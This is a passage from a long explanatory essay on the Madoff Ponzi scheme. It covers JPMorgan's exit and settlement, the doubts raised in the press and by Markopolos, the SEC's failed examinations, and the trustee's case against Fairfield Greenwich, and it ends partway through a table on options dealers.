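| 11 December | Madoff's arrest | $234 million |

JPMorgan cut its own investment in the feeders from about $369 million at the start of October to about $81 million at the arrest, so it lost about $40 million rather than about $250 million. General caution explains part of the selling, since the desk had already asked for $78 million back before the memo. But the traders evidently took the suspicion seriously too, because the bank had not managed to cancel many of its notes, and selling the feeder shares exposed it to a large loss if Madoff kept reporting good returns.

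On 6 January 2014 JPMorgan signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company meets their conditions. Prosecutors charged the bank with failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and failing to report suspicious activity. The bank forfeited $1.7 billion for Madoff's victims. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, fined it $461 million, according to the bureau's *JPMorgan Admits Violation of the Bank Secrecy Act for Failed Madoff Oversight* (2014). The regulator of national banks fined it another $350 million, partly for other failures, according to BankersOnline.

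The Associated Press (2014) reported that prosecutors accused no individual executives. Both charges required the bank to have acted willfully, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) noted that commentators disagreed about whether the admitted facts showed this. A senior compliance officer in New York had the analyst's memo, knew about the UK report and took no steps to examine the account, which seems harder to attribute to carelessness than the abandoned phone call.

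### Two articles in May 2001

JPMorgan staff could have found published reasons to doubt Madoff. Early in 2001 Frank Casey, a colleague of Markopolos, tipped off Michael Ocrant, who wrote for the hedge-fund newsletter MAR/Hedge. Ocrant interviewed professionals for several months and then called Madoff, who met him the same day. Ocrant recalled in Mother Jones' *Weekday at Bernie's* (2009) that Madoff answered questions for two hours without any sign of unease.

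Ocrant's article came out on 1 May. Few people on Wall Street knew that Madoff managed money. Ocrant reported that he managed $6 billion to $7 billion, which would have made his the largest or second-largest hedge fund in a database of more than 1,100. Skeptics asked why he accepted commissions when he could have started his own fund and kept the performance fees. Madoff replied that he did not want to market funds or deal with investors. Some suspected that he topped up the returns with profits from his market-making business, an idea he called ridiculous. In the version on Institutional Investor's website, he said, "The strategy is the strategy and the returns are the returns."

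Six days later, the weekly magazine Barron's published Erin Arvedlund's article "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", according to PBS's *Warnings & Red Flags*. The article reported that Madoff told investors to keep quiet about him and, according to the SEC's copy, that his private accounts had returned an average of 15% a year for more than a decade. Arvedlund (2008), in *Innocence Lost*, recalled that the story began with an options strategist who had tried to reproduce the returns for a client and failed, as had several other options experts. A source at Merrill Lynch had withdrawn client money that a predecessor had placed with Madoff.

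Arvedlund wrote that after publication "there was nothing, silence." Fund-of-funds managers kept repeating rumors about Madoff for years, and he remained in demand. Not all advisers to the feeders could claim ignorance. The trustee's court exhibits against Square One, a smaller feeder, include a copy of the article now on Institutional Investor's website. That copy had been faxed on 30 April 2001.

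At JPMorgan, the Barron's article came up over lunch on 15 June 2007, shortly after the chief risk officer's refusal. Another executive mentioned a "well-known cloud" over Madoff, and the risk officer asked colleagues to search for the articles. A junior employee searched and found nothing.

In October 2008 a compliance officer in New York discussed Madoff with colleagues in a hallway, and one of them found both articles online. The officer was reassured that they dated from 2001, thinking regulators had probably already examined the concerns. But the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that the SEC's examiners had not properly evaluated the red flags in the articles.

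### The belief that Madoff was front-running

Many skeptics thought Madoff's profits were real but came from front-running, the illegal practice of trading ahead of customers' orders. If a customer's order is large enough to push a share's price from $50.00 to $50.10, a broker that first buys 100,000 shares for itself and sells them afterward makes $10,000. Madoff's market-making business saw a huge flow of orders, so front-running seemed to explain how he could earn so much with so little risk. His investors would also have profited from it.

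Ocrant told Mother Jones that front-running was the consensus among the professionals he interviewed. Yet his article never used the term, and it called trading on knowledge of where orders were being placed "entirely legitimate". Ocrant may have softened the point for print, or later remembered the consensus as stronger than it was. The Barron's article did describe front-running as a way to smooth returns.

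A senior investment officer at a JPMorgan predecessor had a similar idea. He met Madoff in about 1993 and later said he had concluded that Madoff might be sharing market-making profits with a client, but a memo from around the time of the meeting records only that he was "very comfortable". In a 2001 submission that the SEC released, Markopolos passed on hearsay that people around the fund boasted of its access to customers' orders. The former trader who spoke to Renaissance described a related abuse, in which Madoff reserved the best trades for the fund.

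The theory that Madoff was front-running was clearly common among professionals who had doubts, since versions of it came from several separate circles. There is much less evidence that it was common among investors. Ocrant's sources were anonymous, and many may never have had money with Madoff. Few investors who stayed in because they believed the theory would say so, since they would be admitting that they had knowingly profited from a crime. Many others suspected nothing, and Arvedlund met people who revered Madoff and felt lucky to have got in.

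Anyone who suspected front-running could also have checked it with arithmetic. A 15% return on $6.5 billion is about $1 billion a year. Madoff's firm traded $740 million a day in 1992, or about $185 billion a year, so at that volume it would have had to make an extra 54 cents on every $100 traded. Volume had surely grown by 2001, but even with five times as much trading, the firm would have needed about 5 extra cents on every $50 share, including shares in the many orders too small to move a price.

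Suspecting one crime can make another seem less likely, because both explain the same evidence. Imagine 1,000 managers, of whom 10 run Ponzi schemes, 50 front-run and 940 are honest. Suppose that half the dishonest managers report returns as smooth as Madoff's, but only one honest manager in 500 does. About 32 managers will have such a record, and only five of them, or about 16%, will be running Ponzi schemes. If the 50 front-runners were honest instead, the figure would be about 72%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a skeptic could reason correctly and still think a Ponzi scheme unlikely.

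Front-running also posed a different risk to investors than a Ponzi scheme. A front-runner's clients would own real securities, and their main worry would be that the authorities might freeze their accounts. Nat Simons described the danger this way, although he also considered a total loss. A front-runner would also have reason to be secretive, so each refusal to answer questions seemed to confirm the milder theory. Ocrant remained convinced that Madoff was committing some kind of fraud, but was stunned in 2008 because he "couldn't believe a Ponzi scheme could operate that long".

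JPMorgan's chief risk officer wrote that an executive at a 2007 lunch had mentioned speculation that Madoff was running a "ponzi scheme", though the executive knew only what he had read in Barron's. The head of the bank's equities business found this hard to believe because the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange regulated Madoff.

### Why a quiet exit warned nobody

When enough skeptics sell an ordinary share, its price falls for everyone to see. But a feeder fund's administrator calculated the value of its shares from Madoff's statements, so the value kept rising however many investors left. JPMorgan held a contract that would pay $5 million if one feeder collapsed completely. On 28 November 2008 a JPMorgan banker refused to sell the contract because it had become "very valuable", but the feeder's investors had no way of knowing that.

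Madoff's prompt payments could make him look safer while they used up other customers' deposits. On 4 November 2008, about $1.3 billion went from Madoff's account to the two feeder groups from which JPMorgan had been withdrawing. Customers still waiting in December found almost nothing left.

Refusals were even harder to see, because firms that had turned Madoff down did not advertise it. New investors could easily learn which well-known funds had accepted him, so they heard only endorsements. Institutional Investor reported that clients trusted him partly because fund-of-funds managers with a reputation for being well informed had approved him.

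In the mid-1990s Madoff and one of JPMorgan's richest private clients were passing tens of millions of dollars back and forth almost every day, using an account Madoff held at another bank. JPMorgan's predecessor credited Madoff's account before the money had cleared, so his balance looked larger and earned extra interest. In 1996 the other bank investigated, found no legitimate purpose for the transfers, closed Madoff's account and filed a suspicious activity report with the US authorities. Its staff say they told JPMorgan's predecessor about the closure, but the predecessor did not know about the report. It made the client repay the interest and let the transfers continue between its own accounts until 2003. In December 2001 alone they came to about $6.8 billion.

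## Why did Harry Markopolos's warnings to the regulator fail?

Unlike most of Wall Street's skeptics, Harry Markopolos sent the SEC written reasons for thinking Madoff was a fraud, five times between May 2000 and April 2008. Staff in the agency's Boston office believed him, and the New York office opened an investigation because of his warnings. But the investigators never confirmed with anyone outside Madoff's firm that he was trading.

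### A request to copy Madoff

In late 1999 Markopolos managed options strategies at Rampart Investment Management in Boston. His colleague Frank Casey, who worked in marketing, had heard New York investors call Madoff the best hedge-fund manager because his returns were so steady. Casey and one of Rampart's partners asked Markopolos to reproduce the strategy so the firm could compete for the same clients. *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), his statement to Congress, describes what followed.

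Markopolos worked from a one-page marketing sheet for a fund called Broyhill All-Weather, which listed the monthly returns of an unnamed "Manager B" from 1993 to March 2000. He suspected fraud within five minutes because he thought the strategy would struggle to earn anything after fees. Rampart ran a similar product that earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of its risk, and it sometimes lagged the market badly.

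He then put the monthly figures into a spreadsheet. Manager B had earned 82% of the S&P 500's return with less than 22% of its risk. Its returns had a 6% correlation with the index's, while Markopolos would have expected a correlation of about 50% and accepted anything from 30% to 60%. Manager B had lost money in three of the 87 months, and the index in 28. He then spent half an hour with the options figures in the Wall Street Journal and found too few contracts to carry out the strategy. After four hours' work, he considered the fraud proved.

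Some of Markopolos's tests did not prove as much as he claimed. He reasoned, for example, that a manager with 33 equal holdings would lose 3.03% in a month if one of the companies collapsed, and that no one could avoid such a loss for seven years. But Madoff claimed to hold shares only for short periods, so he might have been out of the market whenever a company collapsed. The shortage of options was much harder to explain.

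Markopolos suspected that Madoff was either running a Ponzi scheme with fictional returns or earning real returns by front-running. He estimated that a front-runner could make 3 to 12 cents a share by trading 1 to 15 minutes ahead of customers. On the assets he thought Madoff had, that meant returns of 30% to 60%, so he could not rule out front-running.

A trip to Europe in 2002 persuaded Markopolos that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, not front-running. He met 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds of funds, and each boasted that Madoff still took its money even though he had closed his fund to new investors. A Ponzi operator needs new money to survive, while a front-runner would not want it because it would lower his returns and raise the risk of getting caught.

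### What he added each time

Ed Manion, a former trader and portfolio manager who worked in the SEC's Boston office, arranged the first meeting. In May 2000 Markopolos gave eight pages of analysis to Grant Ward, the office's head of enforcement. Markopolos and Manion both left believing that Ward had understood none of it. The New York office, which was responsible for Madoff's firm, never called Markopolos.

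The second submission consisted of the same eight pages, three new ones and a two-page explanation of Madoff's investment process. The SEC's inspector general dates it to March 2001. Markopolos remembers sending it around October, and says Manion had phoned him after the 11 September attacks, convinced that the first report had been lost. March is more likely, because the inspector general could search the agency's own files.

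In October 2005 Markopolos met Mike Garrity, a branch chief in Boston, for several hours. Garrity found some of the mathematics difficult, and Markopolos kept explaining it at the whiteboard until Garrity followed it. About a week later Garrity called to say he had found irregularities that he could not describe, and he referred Markopolos to Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief in New York. Markopolos emailed Cheung a report on Friday 4 November and an improved version the following Monday, which added pages from a Fairfield Sentry offering memorandum.

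The main change since 2000 was that Markopolos now called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and gave front-running only a slight chance. His estimate of the fraud's size had also grown. *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), a House Financial Services Committee hearing transcript, gives his estimates as $3 billion to $7 billion at the first submission, $12 billion to $20 billion at the second and $30 billion at the third.

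### "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud"

Markopolos's 2005 memo ran to 19 single-spaced pages and gave 29 reasons to doubt Madoff's profits, according to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*. He had no inside source and called his finding "a weight-of-the-evidence conclusion", in a passage quoted in Boston College's *Googled*.

The strongest red flags were hard to explain as either honest management or front-running. Besides the missing options, Markopolos included a June 2005 email indicating that Madoff was trying to borrow from a major European bank. A manager with steady profits and billions in easily sold shares should not have needed a loan.

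Markopolos also calculated that Madoff was paying 16% a year for his clients' money, counting both the returns credited to investors and the fees that Madoff let the feeder funds keep. A broker with a profitable strategy could have borrowed at a much lower rate and kept the difference.

Other red flags were weaker evidence of theft because they also fitted a secretive but honest firm. Madoff refused outside audits of his performance, and many funds of funds each believed they had special access to him. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* also quotes Markopolos's objection that the feeders were "privately labeling their own hedge funds which Bernie Madoff secretly runs". This secrecy kept investors from checking on Madoff.

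Markopolos's memo contained mistakes. According to extracts in QuantNet's *Mr Madoff and his Ponzi fund*, he wrote that Madoff's brother-in-law audited the firm and that only the family knew the strategy. The auditor, David Friehling, was not Madoff's brother-in-law, and Frank DiPascali, who ran most of the scheme from day to day, was not family. The memo's 16% figure was probably too high by 2005, because Sentry's yearly returns had by then fallen below 10%, as Markopolos later pointed out. In the version that Knab published, he also wrongly dated his first approach to the SEC to May 1999.

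None of these errors affected the options argument, but they gave a doubtful reader something to object to, as did his tone. In a passage quoted by Skinner (2008), he wrote that "very few people in the world have the mathematical background needed" for such products and that he was one of them.

Markopolos also tried to explain why nobody inside the industry had spoken up. According to Lustig's *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is A Fraud*, his explanation was that nearly everyone knew but would not risk their careers. This was hearsay, and "knew" is too strong, since many of the skeptics suspected only front-running. Not all the big firms stayed away, contrary to a review of his later book on the website Fourmilab. JPMorgan had about $369 million in the feeders at one point.

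Markopolos later came across an example of the silence he had described. In September 2006 a vice president of the Chicago Board Options Exchange told him that several traders in S&P 100 options believed Madoff was a fraud. Staff and traders could not discuss this with the SEC or the press without permission from the exchange's head of public relations. Markopolos passed the lead on, and he says neither the SEC nor the Wall Street Journal ever called. Markopolos himself left his reports unsigned because he thought Madoff might have him killed.

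### How New York received the memo

Cheung forwarded the memo to Peter Lamore, who had helped examine Madoff for the SEC earlier that year. On 10 November, Lamore (2005) told two colleagues in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* that Markopolos wanted to make money and was "on a fishing expedition". Lamore had been "a bit spooked" by emails between the Boston and New York offices about a Ponzi scheme close to collapse, but felt much better after reading the analysis. One of the colleagues, John Nee, replied that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does", though a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely from what they had seen.

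Lamore believed that the examiners' detailed understanding of Madoff's operations refuted most of the memo. Much of that understanding had come from Madoff, the examiners' main contact.

The lawyers in the SEC's Enforcement Division, which investigates violations, then relied on the examiners. In testimony that the SEC released, an Enforcement attorney recalled Lamore saying that the examination had focused on front-running, the second allegation in the memo. So the examiners had not investigated the allegation that Markopolos thought most likely, but the lawyers still gave weight to their opinion of it.

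When the SEC's Enforcement staff opened their case in January 2006, they recorded that Markopolos's complaint "did not contain specific facts about the alleged Ponzi scheme". The complaint listed 29 red flags, so they must have meant the kind of facts an insider would have. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, later told senators that the staff had discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider. Kotz's team asked them what more Markopolos could have supplied, short of a confession from Madoff.

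Markopolos says Cheung never asked him a question and answered his doubts by mentioning that she had handled the multibillion-dollar fraud case against the cable company Adelphia. This is his account, but Kotz also found that the staff had turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. In one email that the SEC released, Markopolos offered to put them in touch with Michael Ocrant, the journalist who had interviewed Madoff in 2001. Ocrant had once met with four or five fund-of-funds managers who put the money Madoff managed at $12 billion to $13 billion, when Madoff admitted to $7 billion.

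In June 2007 Markopolos sent Cheung the offering documents for a new fund that promised investors more than three times Madoff's returns by using borrowed money. He took this as a sign that Madoff was short of cash, since each $1 million from an investor would now bring Madoff about $3 million. In April 2008 he sent the memo to the SEC's new head of risk assessment, heard nothing back and gave up.

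### The inspector general's investigation

On the night of 16 December 2008, five days after Madoff's arrest, SEC chairman Christopher Cox asked Kotz to find out why the agency had not believed the warnings. Kotz's office, which is independent of the staff it investigates, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed or took testimony from 122 people. It also obtained trading records from outside bodies to run the checks that the SEC had not. Its report, OIG-509, came out on 31 August 2009 and is more than 450 pages long.

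Kotz (2009) reported to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's advisory business between June 1992 and December 2008, counting Markopolos's submissions as one. One complaint came from an investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million out of suspicion. The SEC also knew of the two 2001 articles. It responded with three examinations of Madoff's books and two Enforcement investigations. Each time, the staff came close to obtaining an independent record.

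| SEC inquiry | What prompted it | Independent record | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, examination and investigation | Suspicion of Avellino and Bienes | Share records at the Depository Trust Company | Took Madoff's copies instead of asking the company |
| 2004, Washington examination | A hedge-fund manager's complaint | Trade data from the NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a letter and never sent it |
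| 2005, New York examination | Renaissance's emails | Records of a firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account had no activity and did not follow up |
| 2006, Enforcement investigation | Markopolos's memo | NASD data on options positions | Learned that he had none on the date in question and did not follow up |
| 2006, Enforcement investigation | Markopolos's memo | Records of Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

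The Washington examiners said that reviewing the NASD's data would have taken too long, but there would have been very little to review because Madoff was not making the trades. In 2005 the assistant director who received the reply about the inactive account did not share it with the examiners, according to their testimony.

Kotz told the senators that a single letter or phone call would have exposed the scheme. Consultants hired by the SEC Office of Inspector General were a little more cautious. They compared the trades on one feeder's statements for a few days in March 2005 with those that Madoff's firm had cleared and settled. They concluded that the gap was a serious red flag that would probably have led investigators to the fraud after further inquiry. Their caution is reasonable because Madoff's market-making business did trade shares, so the outside records would not have been blank.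 But the fake trades were much too large to hide among the real ones.

Staff on both the 2004 and 2005 examinations were fairly inexperienced, and few had the expertise to recognize this kind of fraud. Their managers kept the examinations focused on front-running, although the complaints that prompted them raised the question of whether Madoff was trading options at all. When junior examiners wanted to go further, supervisors told them it was outside the scope. Both teams found that Madoff's secretive advisory business earned far more than his famous market-making firm, but neither saw this as cause for concern.

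The two examinations overlapped, and neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff told the New York team that he had already given Washington the same information. According to Kotz in the Senate Banking Committee's hearing transcript (2010), the examiners had been about to confront Madoff with contradictions in his answers, but they were embarrassed and lost momentum.

The SEC's New York team did not contact the feeder funds because it feared this might expose its staff to legal liability. Yet several of Madoff's clients were funds registered with the SEC, which had a right to see their records. The SEC's enforcement division did interview Fairfield Greenwich, but only after Madoff had coached the firm's staff on what to say.

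The Enforcement lawyers caught Madoff in lies almost immediately and then accepted his explanations. He told them that his options trades took place in Europe, and they did not ask the SEC's Office of International Affairs, which could have helped them check. They spent most of the investigation on whether he should register as an investment adviser and whether the feeders had told investors enough about his role. Madoff registered in 2006, and the SEC's adviser examiners did not inspect him afterward.

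### The SEC's clean record as reassurance

Madoff used these failures to attract money. When potential investors hesitated, he mentioned that the SEC had examined him, which Kotz found helped persuade them. The examinations also reassured people who had done their own research, such as the staff at Renaissance who wanted to keep the investment. The SEC's regulation of the brokerage business may have reassured others about the advisory accounts. His registration in 2006 must have helped too, although it resulted from an investigation into whether he was running a Ponzi scheme.

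The more likely an examination is to catch a fraud, the more a clean result should reassure investors. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that Madoff is a fraud. If an examination would catch nine frauds out of ten, a clean result reduces that chance to about 2%. If the examiners never check whether the trades happened, they will probably miss the fraud, and the chance stays near 20%. But the SEC does not publish its examinations, so investors could not tell which kind Madoff had passed.

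The SEC's staff relied on Madoff's reputation. Many did not believe that a former Nasdaq chairman and SEC adviser could be running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff sat with junior examiners for hours, dropping names and telling them he was on the short list to become the agency's next chairman.

Investors trusted Madoff partly because the SEC had examined him, and the examiners went easy on him partly because so many people trusted him. The money he attracted made him look more respectable, and each examination that found no fraud made the next complaint look less plausible. Lamore, for example, dismissed the 2005 memo partly because it repeated allegations the SEC had heard before.

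### Corruption, incompetence, deference, incentives or the messenger?

Kotz found no evidence that anyone who worked on the examinations or investigations had a financial or other improper connection to Madoff that influenced the work, though many people assumed after the collapse that Madoff must have bribed someone. He also did not find that senior officials had tried to interfere. He looked closely at Eric Swanson, an assistant director in the examinations office who later married Madoff's niece Shana, and concluded that the relationship had not affected the examinations. Some old emails were missing because of faulty backups, and the record was probably incomplete even after consultants restored many of them. Still, the ordinary mistakes it shows are enough to explain the outcome without a bribe.

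Markopolos had little reason to protect the SEC, but in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009) he said he found no discrepancy between the inspector general's report and his own experience. He blamed "systemic and structural incompetence" rather than corruption. He reasoned that a corrupt employee would have shown Madoff the memo, and that Madoff would then have tried to silence him, but nobody did.

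Incompetence is a good explanation for Ward's blank reaction in 2000 and for the lawyers who could not follow the options argument, but a poorer one for what happened later. Nobody needs to understand options to see that a firm claiming billions of dollars of them should have some on record. Garrity also struggled with the mathematics, but he grasped the point in an afternoon because he kept asking questions.

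The Washington Times (2009) reported that Senator Charles Grassley blamed "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite" and that Markopolos had complained in February of "an unwillingness to take on a big player". The staff gave more credit to Madoff's implausible answers than to the people who complained about him. But they did question him under oath, and some junior examiners wanted to press on. Senior staff, who had the authority to challenge Madoff, deferred to him most. According to Kotz, they did not support the junior examiners when Madoff became aggressive.

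The way the SEC measured its work made this worse. Managers cared about the number of examinations completed each year, and one supervisor told examiners who wanted more time at Madoff's firm to move on to the next examination. Checking with outsiders took time and could be embarrassing, and an examination closed with questions unanswered counted as much as a thorough one. This would explain why the staff left letters unsent and replies unread, which poor mathematics and awe of Madoff don't fully explain.

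Markopolos was also easy to dismiss. He had first studied Madoff for a firm that wanted Madoff's clients, and his cover note to Cheung discussed the SEC's rewards for informants. But he also explained in the note that the rewards applied only to insider-trading cases, so he could have earned one for exposing front-running but not for exposing a Ponzi scheme. Kotz told the senators that if Markopolos had been after money, he would have pushed the front-running theory instead. The people whose concerns prompted the 2004 and 2005 examinations had no such motive. One was a respected hedge-fund manager, and the others were Renaissance employees writing to each other. The SEC still missed the fraud both times. Distrust of Markopolos therefore explains the rudeness he met in New York better than it explains the SEC's overall failure.

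The SEC's Boston office did trust Markopolos. SEC managers worried at the time about offices hoarding good cases, so Boston sent this one to New York, where Madoff was. The head of the Boston office took the unusual step of emailing the head of the New York office to stress that the complaint was serious, and Boston checked a couple of weeks later that someone had been assigned to it. Kotz thought that if Boston had kept the case, it would probably have uncovered the fraud.

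## What did Fairfield Greenwich's managers do when doubts reached them?

Fairfield Greenwich Group received Madoff's advisory records every month for 18 years, while the SEC's staff looked at them a few times in 16 years. The trustee is suing the firm's companies and partners, alleging they knew that Madoff was not trading. The defendants say Madoff deceived them as he deceived everyone else, and in December 2025 they asked the bankruptcy court to decide part of the case in their favor without a trial. *Trustee's Responses to Defendants' Statement of Material Facts* (Picard, 2026) responds to their version of events point by point, and *Trustee's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Picard, 2026) gives the trustee's own.

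Some of the evidence is documents from the time. Much of the rest is testimony that people gave years later, when they had money and reputations to protect. *Declaration of Erika K. Thomas* (Thomas, 2026), by one of the trustee's lawyers, lists the exhibits and their dates. The trustee's side chose the transcript excerpts, and two months later *Supplemental Declaration of Erika K. Thomas* (Thomas, 2026) added pages that the trustee's side had cited but left out.

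The managers' conduct could mean that they believed Madoff was trading and thought their checks were good enough. It could also mean that they suspected something was wrong and deliberately avoided finding out, or that they knew there were no trades. Whether they were honest with clients is a separate question, because someone who believed in Madoff could still exaggerate how closely the firm checked on him.

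### The reviewer and the custodian

Walter Noel, a private banker, started the consulting business that became Fairfield Greenwich in 1983. Jeffrey Tucker, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, worked for a fund manager that rented space in Noel's office. Tucker's father-in-law had an account with Madoff and introduced them, and in 1989 they invested $1.5 million as a test. Tucker testified that in the early years he checked some of Madoff's reported share prices himself, but the trustee does not accept this.

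In January 1995 Tucker hired Gil Berman, an options trader he had worked with, to report each month on the funds' statements. Berman testified in 2013 that Tucker told him to "please just report the activity" and leave out any commentary. According to Picard, Fairfield never gave Berman the trading guidelines it had agreed with Madoff. Trade confirmations usually reached him weeks or months after he finished his report.

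Fairfield exaggerated this work to its auditor and to an investor. Notes of a meeting in April 2000 record Tucker telling the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), that Berman "ensures consistency of the trading prices". In 2003 the firm told the investor, Banco Atlantico, that Berman verified all the portfolio's activity and pricing every month. Berman testified that he had never done anything with trading prices, but he seems to have misremembered. In 1996 he reported the sale of Oracle shares above the day's high, and the trustee accepts that his reports covered such checks.

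The arrangement shows that Fairfield did not do the careful verification it advertised, but its managers could still have sincerely believed in Madoff. They may have told the reviewer to leave out commentary to avoid bad news, or because they wanted a short summary. The monthly reviews are evidence against the managers knowing that the trades were fake, since showing the statements to an options trader would have risked exposing the fraud.

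Citco did little as Sentry's custodian. It took the role in September 1994, but BLMIS kept the shares as sub-custodian. In 1995 Citco asked Sentry to sign a waiver freeing it from responsibility for anything BLMIS did, including a default. Fairfield had chosen BLMIS, so a cautious bank might have wanted this waiver even if it trusted Madoff. By 2000, though, Citco's staff wanted Madoff's auditor to confirm that the assets existed, and the trustee says Tucker ignored their concerns. Ger-Jan Meijer, an internal auditor at Citco, testified in 2012 that he had questioned for years whether the assets were there. By then investors were suing Citco too, which gave its staff a reason to stress what they had told Fairfield.

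Fairfield needed a separate custodian on paper because the Irish Stock Exchange, where it listed Sentry, required one. Picard says that for at least a dozen years, the firm's offering documents did not disclose that Citco was custodian in name only. The omission misled clients about who held their shares, but keeping the listing was reason enough for it, so it does not show whether Fairfield believed the shares existed.

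### One trade on a screen

Tucker testified that he phoned Madoff soon after two articles in May 2001 questioned Madoff's returns, and then visited him. Madoff and Frank DiPascali showed him a list of purchases and sales and invited him to pick any stock and date. He picked AOL Time Warner. They produced a paper record of every customer's AOL shares, including Sentry's. Madoff then displayed on a computer what he said were the central records of the Depository Trust Company. The number of AOL shares under BLMIS's name matched the total on paper. Tucker told his colleagues and Citco that he had confirmed the assets existed.

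A genuine DTC record was the right thing to ask for, but Tucker saw this one on Madoff's own computer. He told Massachusetts regulators in 2009 that he had never seen a DTC screen before and did not get a printout. He had brought no documents and relied on his memory of trades from six months earlier.

The trustee doubts that Tucker's visit took place. Tucker kept no notes. The building has entry records for virtually all visitors, but none for him that month, and Madoff's calendar does not mention him. Travel records suggest that Madoff spent most of May in Europe. Tucker also gave the SEC a different account in 2006 from the one he gave after Madoff's arrest. According to the trustee, his accounting expert found nothing besides Fairfield's own testimony to suggest that BLMIS's computers could display a fake DTC screen on demand (Dubinsky, 2024, *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky*). The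 fake DTC reports that DiPascali described in his testimony were on paper and required a special high-speed printer.

These points make Tucker's account doubtful but do not disprove it. He may have misdated the visit, since the second article came out on 7 May and the trustee's memorandum discusses only the records for that month. BLMIS's files also contained typed text imitating DTC screens, so somebody there had prepared to deceive anyone who asked to see one. The trustee calls the story "provably false" in one passage and "probably not true" in another.

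If the visit happened as Tucker described it, Madoff went out of his way to deceive him, and Tucker was not yet in on the fraud. If Tucker invented it, Fairfield lied to its clients about its main check on Madoff. That would not prove Tucker knew the trades were fake, because a manager who trusted Madoff might invent a check to calm nervous clients.

The trustee also argues that Tucker revealed his own suspicions by checking whether the assets existed, since neither article had suggested that they were missing. This inference is weak because Citco had been asking about the assets since 2000, and Tucker, a former enforcement lawyer, might well have thought of theft unprompted.

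Even if Tucker's account is true, he checked only one stock on one day. According to Picard, Fairfield relied on this check for years and told investors that it made such checks regularly. Telling investors this goes beyond honest trust in Madoff, because the firm knew whether it had repeated the check.

### Emails about trades that never happened

The best documents for the defense are emails among Fairfield's staff about Madoff's trades. In April 2002 a statement seemed to show that Madoff had bet against Treasury bills, and a colleague of Tucker's doubted that he had. Tucker called the trade "atypical" and planned to ask Madoff about it. In another email, Daniel Lipton, the chief financial officer, reported that share prices had already risen 4.5% past the level at which Madoff's calls capped his gains, and added, "Just gotta have faith." The defendants date this email to October 2004,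 but it must come from October 2002, because it describes a trade made on Friday 11 October 2002 and was written the following week.

In October 2003 Sentry's portfolio fell by about $30 million in a week. Someone at Madoff's office blamed much of the fall on Bank of America, whose shares had dropped after it announced a merger. Amit Vijayvergiya, who became the firm's chief risk officer in Bermuda, calculated that the bank accounted for only 20% of the fall. He also noticed that the portfolio's shares were no longer moving in step with the index, although the strategy required them to. He passed the analysis to Lipton, who sent it on to Tucker.

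In December 2003 Vijayvergiya and another partner, Philip Toub, speculated about whether Madoff would break his habit of staying out of the market at year-end. Vijayvergiya thought he might, because options were cheap and the year's return could otherwise be around 8%. The following April Madoff scolded Tucker for giving clients details about the timing of trades. Noel suggested sharing such information only after a trade was over.

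People who knew there were no trades would have had little reason to guess privately about Madoff's next trade. Picard responds that a jury should decide whether the writers believed what they wrote, and he cites other emails that he says reveal knowledge of the fraud. He also suggests that Vijayvergiya may have filled his notebooks, more than 4,000 handwritten pages, to protect himself from later blame. That could explain the notebooks, but it is a strained explanation for gossip between colleagues. The emails are good evidence that their writers did not know of the fraud in 2002 to 2004. They also show that Vijayvergiya could test an explanation from Madoff's office and find it inadequate.

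### What PwC checked

Fairfield's lawyers point out that PwC audited the funds and never reported a sign of fraud. The defendants say that Lipton went with PwC to Madoff's office and believed he saw its auditors confirm that the assets existed. Albert van Nijen of Citco was also on that visit, in December 2002. Within a day or so, he wrote to his colleagues that PwC had not performed the tests agreed in advance and had only compared some trades of another feeder, Kingate, with Madoff's records. He also reported that Madoff's office had brushed off his attempt to match Treasury bill statements to its books.

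According to the trustee, Meijer, who supervised Van Nijen, testified that Van Nijen blamed Lipton for the failure. Lipton testified in 2013 that he thought he had witnessed existence testing. When lawyers asked whether PwC should have done more, he said he did not know what procedures it had performed. Van Nijen's email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, before anyone was looking for someone to blame.

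PwC visited again in December 2004, and this time it only interviewed Madoff. In a letter to Fairfield the following March, it said that its procedures were not meant to detect fraud and that it had tested no controls. After that, Fairfield's managers could not reasonably believe that PwC had verified Madoff's business.

Fairfield's managers could still take some comfort from PwC's opinions on Sentry's own accounts. An auditor who approves a fund's accounts is also saying that its assets exist, and nearly all of Sentry's assets were with Madoff. The trustee objects that PwC's engagement letter excluded a detailed audit of transactions. But the wording he quotes refers to an audit designed to find errors or fraud too small to distort the accounts materially. Billions in missing assets would have been material, so the clause gives his objection little support.

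Picard's argument about what Fairfield told its auditor, PwC, is stronger. In 2006 Lipton described Friehling & Horowitz, the firm that audited BLMIS, to PwC as a "boutique firm specializing in broker dealers". According to Picard, Fairfield had known since 2005 that the firm had one employee and sales of only $180,000. Lipton also did not tell PwC that the SEC had investigated Madoff. If these allegations are right, Fairfield relied on an audit that it had helped to weaken, so it could not simply have trusted PwC's opinion. But Lipton could have misled PwC either to hide a fraud or to avoid a question that might embarrass Madoff.

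### The unnamed options dealers

Fairfield maintained that Madoff traded his options privately. If so, the strategy depended on dealers who could pay after a crash. Clients asked who the dealers were, and the answers they got changed over time.

| Date | Who answered whom | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Vijayvergiya to two investors | Merrill Lynch and Deutsche Bank were among them | Trustee's account of Fairfield's records |
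| May 2005 | Vijayvergiya to sales staff in a mock client meeting | 8 to 12 well-capitalized firms for each trade | Training document |
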